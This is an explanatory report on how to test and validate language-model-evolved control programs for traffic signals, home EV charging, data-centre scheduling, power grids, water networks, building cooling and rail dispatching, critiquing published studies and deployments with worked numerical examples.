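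### Why a trial can't settle crash risk

Crashes at any one junction are too rare for a normal trial to detect a modest increase. If crash counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, the number of junction-years needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × (a + b)/(a − b)²

where a and b are the yearly crash rates under the two controllers. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 crashes a year takes 7.84 × 11 = 86 junction-years in each group. With 20 junctions per group, the trial would last more than four years. Real crash rates differ between junctions, which makes the required number higher still.

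A trial can detect a large increase in crashes much sooner. If the crash rate doubled from 5 to 10, about five junction-years per group would be enough. For smaller changes, the team has to rely on near misses recorded on video, red-light running and the protections in the cabinet. It should also keep collecting crash data from every site for years after the trial, because pooled results from many junctions may eventually show a change too small to detect at any single site.

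### The nearest precedents for evolved code

No street trial of an evolved signal program has been published, so a team has to look at other uses of AI in signal control. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, an August 2026 review, finds that operational authority over signals remains with established control methods. It concludes that the evidence supports using language models for tasks such as suggesting strategies or configuring a controller within limits, but does not show that they control traffic better.

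The closest technical match is probably *An Offline Meta Black-box Optimization Framework* (2024), which collected five weeks of camera data, trained a model on the first four, calculated green times for each hour of the last week, and installed the resulting plan at 26 real signals. Like Wang and colleagues' program, the method runs offline and produces a fixed plan. In a three-day comparison, traffic flowed better than under the old plan in most hours. With three days per controller and the 8 percent variation assumed above, a trial would reliably detect only changes of about 24 percent or more, so the installation is better evidence that the approach is practical than of how much it helps.

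Traffic-R1's six-week trial in China was longer, but it alternated weekly between the model and manual control. Each controller therefore ran for only three weeks, and one week of bad weather could change the result considerably. Experts approved the model's timing plans, so the trial tested the model and its reviewers together.

Green Light has spread furthest. According to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, it began in 2023 with five Seattle junctions and a dozen other cities. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* now lists 18 cities on four continents. Google says it could cut stops by up to 30 percent, a best case well above Boston's 20 percent average. Surtrac has grown too, and Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) reports a 2022 plan for nearly 150 Pittsburgh junctions.

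Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports that Vancouver started a Green Light pilot on 17 July 2026 and will run it until the end of 2027. That is more than enough time to run each timing plan for 40 days. Google says engineers can apply a recommendation in as little as five minutes, so switching back and forth between the old and new plans should be practical. This would produce much better evidence than another before-and-after comparison.

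## Applying the same tests to power, data centres and water

The procedure for validating a signal program also suits other infrastructure, but the tests have to reflect how each system physically behaves. A poor job placement in a data centre wastes some memory until the job ends, whereas a wrong command on a power grid can black out a region within minutes, and restoring supply can take hours. The faster a failure spreads and the harder it is to undo, the less a team can safely learn from a live trial.

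This table gives typical cases:

| System | Simulator | Hard limits | Worst credible failure | Fallback | Trial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signal | Model of individual vehicles | Conflicting greens, yellow and crossing times | Crash, or an ambulance stuck in gridlock | Fixed-time plan, then flashing lights | Alternate days |
| Home car charging | Battery, household and price model, plus the street's cables | Charger power, battery range, transformer capacity | Many homes switch together and overload the street | Staggered charging by timer | Homes chosen at random, with a cap per street |
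| Data-centre scheduling | Replay of recorded workloads | Capacity of each machine | Jobs wait or fail at many sites | Previous scheduling rule | A few groups of machines first |
| Transmission grid | Full power-flow model with outages | Line loading and voltage after any single loss | Blackout that spreads from line to line | Operators, existing plan and automatic protection | Advice to operators |
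| Water network | Pipe-flow model plus a pressure-surge model | Pressure, tank levels, water quality | Burst main, or low pressure that lets dirty water in | Local pressure and level controls | One pressure zone, with staff on site |
| Building cooling | Heat and airflow model | Equipment limits, fresh air, room temperature | Overheated hospital ward or server room | Existing thermostat control | Alternate weeks |
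| Rail dispatching | Model of trains and track sections | Routes that the signalling system permits | Trains block each other and close a line | Human dispatcher | Advice to dispatchers |

Evolved code has been tested in a simulation study of home charging and deployed in production for data-centre scheduling. No published study appears to have used a language model to evolve control code for transmission grids, water networks, building cooling or rail dispatching.

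### A program that charges a car and sells power back

In *Evolving LLM-Derived Control Policies for Residential EV Charging...*, Purnananda, Wruck and Guo (2026) evolved a program for one simulated household in New South Wales, Australia, with rooftop solar panels and a charger that can also discharge the car's battery to the house or the grid. Every five minutes, the program chooses a power between −7 kW (discharging) and +7 kW (charging). The score is the money earned from trading electricity, with penalties for a low battery and an unsatisfied driver.

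The search is simpler than EvoSignal's because it repeatedly revises one program. GPT-4o receives limits, such as a 20 percent minimum battery level, and examples of decisions by a hand-written controller, which stores surplus solar power in the car and sells power when the price passes $0.35 per kWh. The model then writes a Python function, the EV2Gym simulator runs it for several days, and the next prompt lists the profit and the mistakes.

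Purnananda and colleagues compared four ways of using the language model:

| Method | Baseline profit | New profit | New profit as a share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code from instructions alone | 8.865 | 6.210 | 70% |
| Write code that copies the baseline's decisions | 8.865 | 6.790 | 77% |
| Write code from examples, then revise it for profit | 2.660 | 3.150 | 118% |
| Choose the charging power live, without fixed code | 8.865 | 16.843 | 190% |

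The third method produced the evolved program. Its profit was 118 percent of the baseline's, a gain of 18 percent. The paper's conclusion, however, says that the programs outperformed human-designed rules "by 118%", which would mean more than double the profit.

If the profits are in dollars, the program earned 49 cents more than the baseline over 1,500 five-minute steps, or about five days. At that rate it would earn an extra $34 a year, and evolving it cost only about 20 cents. The live language model earned about $8 more than its baseline, but its queries cost $8 to $10, so the household would have gained nothing.

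Even the 18 percent gain has weak support. All ten versions of the program beat the baseline, including the first, so repeated revision can't explain the whole gain. Purnananda and colleagues picked the most profitable version using the same simulated days and report no test on other days or homes. They drew the 1,500-step tests from periods of volatile prices, which give a trading program more opportunities than an ordinary week.

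The two baseline figures also show how much profit depends on the conditions. The paper says the 8.865 came from longer runs of 2,500 steps, but one of its printed prompts gives an average profit per step that implies 1,500. With either run length, the same hand-written controller earned at least twice as much per step in one test as in the other. An 18 percent gain in one test is therefore poor evidence of what the evolved program would earn in another. The different baselines also prevent a fair ranking of the four methods.

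### Reading the charging program

Purnananda and colleagues credit the search with discovering how to use a 24-hour price forecast to charge before expensive periods. The program they print can't do this, because the forecast isn't among its inputs. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
if buying price < 0.10 and battery < 80%
        and departure is more than 150 minutes away:
    charge at full power
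otherwise, if selling price > 0.13 and battery > 70%
        and household load > 0.5 kW and solar output < 0.2 kW:
    discharge at full power
otherwise:
    do nothing
```

This code makes it easy to prove that the program never starts a five-minute discharge with the battery at 70 percent or less, so its trading won't drain the battery close to the 20 percent minimum.

The program fails an equally simple progress property, that the car should have enough charge for its next trip. Suppose the car comes home at 15 percent and the price stays at 0.12 all night. The program does nothing, so the car is still at 15 percent in the morning. The prompt told the language model to put charging first below 20 percent, whatever the price, but the printed code contains no such rule. This shows why a limit stated in a prompt needs a separate check. The code also ignores surplus solar power when deciding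 whether to charge, even though using local solar was one of the study's aims.

Early versions of the program often flickered, switching between +7 kW and −7 kW at successive steps. Purnananda and colleagues say that adding conditions on household load and solar output fixed this. The conditions probably reduce the flicker, but the printed program can still flicker on a cloudy evening. With the battery at 75 percent, a household load of 0.6 kW and departure five hours away, the car charges at full power when the price is 0.09. If the price rises to 0.14 five minutes later, the car discharges at full power, then charges again if the price falls back.

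The gap between the two price thresholds prevents flicker only when price changes are small. A more reliable rule would store the last direction and forbid a reversal for, say, 30 minutes. The charger could enforce this itself, and a tester could check it with a made-up price series that jumps at every step.

### Battery wear, grid limits and many identical homes

The score counts electricity costs but leaves out battery wear. The program can buy at just under 10 cents per kWh and sell at just over 13 cents. If 10 percent of the energy is lost, the electricity for each kWh sold costs about 11.1 cents, which leaves a margin of about 2 cents. If a replacement battery costs $9,000 and can deliver 150,000 kWh over its life, wear costs another 6 cents per kWh, so the trade loses about 4 cents per kWh although the simulator records a profit.

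Including wear might still improve the evolved program's result relative to the baseline. In one simulation, the evolved program discharged nine times, while the baseline went through 132 charging and discharging cycles. Purnananda and colleagues could find out by adding a wear cost to the score and rerunning both.

The larger omission is the other homes on the street. If 60 homes share a transformer rated at 200 kW and each uses 1.5 kW, their normal load is 90 kW. If 30 of them have this charger and respond to the same low price, their cars add 210 kW and the total reaches 300 kW. That is 50% above the transformer's rating, even though each home stays within its own 7 kW charging limit.

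Flicker also becomes more serious with many homes. One charger switching from +7 to −7 kW changes the load by 14 kW, which is too little to matter to the grid. If 100,000 chargers switched at the same time, the change would be 1,400 MW, about the output of two large coal-fired generating units. The simulation also treats the electricity price as fixed in advance, but that much extra supply would lower the real price and cut the profit.

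A validator should therefore simulate many copies of the program on one local network, increasing the share of homes that use it until the network breaches a cable, transformer or voltage limit. Random start delays would make the jump in demand less sudden, but all 30 cars could still end up charging at once. The network needs a cap on total charging power that the evolved program can't override, and chargers need a safe setting for when they lose contact with whatever enforces the cap.

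A field trial could then assign homes at random to the old or new rule. If weekly profit varies between homes with a standard deviation of 60 percent of the average, detecting an 18 percent gain takes about 175 homes in each group. The homes should be spread over many streets so that the trial doesn't overload any one street.

*Adaptive Self-Improvement for Smarter Energy Systems using Agentic Policy Search* (2025) describes a related method in which a language model writes and revises battery-control code. If five attempts fail to produce correct code, the method restarts that iteration. This check removes broken programs, but a program that runs correctly can still have all the problems above.

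### Google's data-centre scheduling rule

Google's deployment is a stronger case because the evolved code runs on real machines. Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has idle processors, or the reverse, and the leftover capacity is stranded because no new job fits.

AlphaEvolve started from the existing production rule and found a new one for ranking machines. For each machine, let c be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The score is

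−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a higher score is better. The last two terms penalise an uneven fit. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.0 |
| B | 16 | 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.80 | −4.6 |
| C | 40 | 160 GB | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.2 |

Machine B comes last because the job would leave it with 12 free cores and only 4 GB of memory. The rule also ranks the nearly empty machine C above A, although packing methods commonly fill the tightest space first. An engineer can see this at once and ask whether it suits the workload. The formula divides by c and m, so a tester should check what happens if a job requests no processor time or no memory.

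During the search, a simulator scored candidate rules on past snapshots of Google's jobs and machines. Google then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. The winner beat the production rule, and Google installed it across the whole fleet, where measurements agreed with the simulator. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

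This sequence follows much of the procedure for signals, including a held-out test and a measurement in real use. The announcement gives no error range and doesn't explain how Google separated the rule's effect from other changes. But a gain that lasts for more than a year across a whole fleet is much better evidence than a few days in a simulator. In *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) reviewed many uses of language models in this field. They found that the size of the reported gains in scheduling and serving depends partly on whether they were measured in a simulator, a real cluster or a production system. They also warn that a program can score well on a recorded workload and still cost more or break a requirement once installed.

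Google's evolved rule can do little harm because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found to be available and able to run a job. A bad ranking can waste capacity or make jobs wait, but it can't put a job on a machine without enough memory. EvoSignal's four conflict-free phases similarly limit its programs.

Mistakes are also fairly easy to undo. Google can restore the old rule for new jobs and move some existing ones, including virtual machines, which are software versions of complete computers. Many bad placements disappear when the job ends. In an example from Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, a new virtual machine has an expected life of 0.2 days, or about five hours, but one that has already run for a week has an expected ten days left. Restoring the old rule therefore wouldn't remove every bad placement immediately.

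Restoring the previous code can't undo a blackout or help a driver who has already entered a junction on a wrong green. In a data centre, there is usually time to detect a growing amount of stranded memory before anyone is hurt. It still makes sense to install a new rule on a few groups of machines first, because a fault in a rule that runs everywhere can affect every service at once.

Google tested some of its other evolved code without a simulator. AlphaEvolve tuned a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models by timing each version on the real chips, with half of the collected input sizes held out for testing. The calculation became 23 percent faster. Infrastructure teams can rarely test candidates on real equipment, because every failed candidate would have real consequences.

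### Surviving the loss of any one component

Grid operators plan for the system to keep working after it loses any one component, such as a line, transformer or generator. They call this the N-1 criterion, where N is the number of components.

Suppose three identical lines carry 240 MW from a wind farm to a city, and each can safely carry 100 MW. With all three working, each carries 80 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 120 MW each, so the grid fails the N-1 test. To pass, the operator has to keep the total at or below 200 MW.

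The overload can also spread. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains that a persistent overload may cause a line to disconnect. If a second line disconnects, the third would have to carry all 240 MW. Even when the first failure causes no overload, the operator has to prepare for the next one by reducing the total to 100 MW, because only two lines are left.

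Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites*, write the test as a formula. For each line, they take the largest flow across all the outages:

F = largest |flow after outage o|

The line passes if F is no greater than its limit. To measure how badly a grid fails, they add up the excess over all lines:

overload = sum of max(0, F − limit)

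In the example, F is 120 MW for every line, so the overload is 3 × 20 = 60 MW. An evaluator that simulated only the intact grid would report zero overload. If sending 240 MW were cheaper than sending 200 MW, the search would then favour a program that made the grid insecure, and its score would not reveal the problem before a line failed.

To test a control program, an engineer could:

1. Run the program for one hour of demand and apply its commands to a simulated grid.
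2. Remove one component, recalculate every flow and voltage, and record any limit that fails.
3. Restore the component and repeat for each of the others, including the program's own computer and data link.
4. Let the program respond to each outage and check that its new commands arrive in time and leave the grid ready for the next failure.
5. Repeat for hours with different demand, wind and planned maintenance.

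With 2,000 components and 1,000 hours, step 2 alone takes two million calculations. At a tenth of a second each, that would take a little over two days on one processor core. Unlike the pairwise tests for signals, this test covers every failure on the list, one at a time, but it can miss combinations of failures.

Westerbeck and colleagues show how to combine such tests with a fast search. Their system looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines by opening switches and regrouping connections at substations. A simplified "DC" calculation scores tens of thousands of layouts per second. The best layouts then get a full AC calculation, which is much slower but also covers voltage. Operators review the results and run further studies of short circuits and stability if needed. The whole search takes under 15 minutes, which leaves time for review within the 30 to 45 minutes that planners in Belgium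 and Germany normally have. As of May 2026, planners at two European grid operators were evaluating it.

That system evolves switch positions. It uses no language model and produces no control program, so it isn't evidence that evolved code works on a grid. Its sequence of a quick calculation, a full check and a human decision would still be a sensible way to first test such code.

In the closest study from power systems, *Automated Heuristic Design for Unit Commitment Using Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used FunSearch to evolve a program that decides which of ten generators to run in each hour of a day. Its best schedule cost $4,884, 6.7 percent less than the $5,236 schedule from a genetic algorithm. That result is the best of repeated runs on one day's data, and the paper gives the number of runs as 50 in one place and 20 in another. Grid operators commonly solve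 this problem with mathematical optimisation, which would be a more demanding baseline.

The published model also has no power lines and requires no spare generating capacity. Three generators running at their full output of 100 MW each could exactly meet a demand of 300 MW and satisfy the model's limits. If one failed, the system would be 100 MW short. The study shows that a language model can evolve a scheduling program for a small cost-minimisation problem, but it does not test whether the schedule would survive a failure.

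Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had also improved a neural network that looks for the lowest-cost workable power flows in a grid, raising the share of cases in which it found a feasible solution from 14 percent to over 88 percent. The evolved code improved a planning tool and did not control a grid. The improvement could save a lot of computing time, but a controller would still need another method for the remaining cases.

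### Water, building cooling and rail

A water network can fail slowly or very quickly. If demand exceeds supply by 100 litres a second, a tank holding 2,000 cubic metres takes about five and a half hours to empty, so staff may have time to step in. A pump that stops suddenly can send a pressure wave through the pipes within seconds.

A standard formula gives the size of this surge:

change in pressure head = wave speed × change in water speed / 9.81

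If pressure waves travel through a pipe at 1,000 m/s, suddenly stopping water that flows at 1 m/s changes the pressure by about 102 metres of head (the height of an equivalent column of water). For comparison, *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) flags any pressure below 20 metres or above 60.

EPANET, the usual open-source simulator for water networks, would miss dangerous pressure surges. According to *Stability and Controllability Margins of Water Network Hydraulics* (2026), it treats pump switching as instantaneous, and its results can differ from those of a more detailed model when a major pump trips or a main valve closes quickly. An evolved program that switched pumps every few minutes to follow the electricity price might look excellent in EPANET but burst a pipe in practice. The team should replay the winning program's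 commands in a surge model and have the pump's own controller enforce gradual changes. On a 5 km main, a pressure wave takes 10 seconds to travel to the far end and back, so a valve should normally take much longer than that to close.

No published study appears to have evolved water-control code with a language model. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) evolves neural networks rather than code.

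*Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation* (2025) uses a language model to evolve rules for detecting faults in buildings' heating and cooling equipment. The method starts with a simple threshold rule, and the model then combines and revises rules. A bad detection rule misses a fault or sends a technician to the wrong place, whereas a bad control rule could overheat a hospital ward. There seems to be no published work on evolved code that controls the cooling itself. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review from September, finds that the more credible control studies give language models limited support roles, in which simulation, optimisation or a person checks what the model proposes.

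If a team did evolve a cooling program, it could test it in BOPTEST, a public set of simulated buildings for comparing controllers. A field trial would need longer blocks than a signal trial because walls and floors store heat. A program that lets a building warm up on Monday leaves extra heat for Tuesday's controller to remove. Alternating controllers weekly and excluding the first day of each block from the analysis would reduce this problem.

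Rail dispatching also appears to have no published example of evolved code. *EvoDR* (2026) evolves dispatching rules with a language model, but for factory jobs. On a railway, the signalling system already prevents conflicting routes, so the main danger from a dispatching program is that traffic stops. Suppose a single-track line has a passing place with two tracks. The program sends two eastbound trains into it, one on each track, while a westbound train approaches on the single track ahead. Every movement is safe, but none of the trains can then go forward until one reverses. A validator should therefore check that every train can still reach its destination after each decision, and let dispatchers accept or reject the program's suggestions before allowing it to set routes itself.
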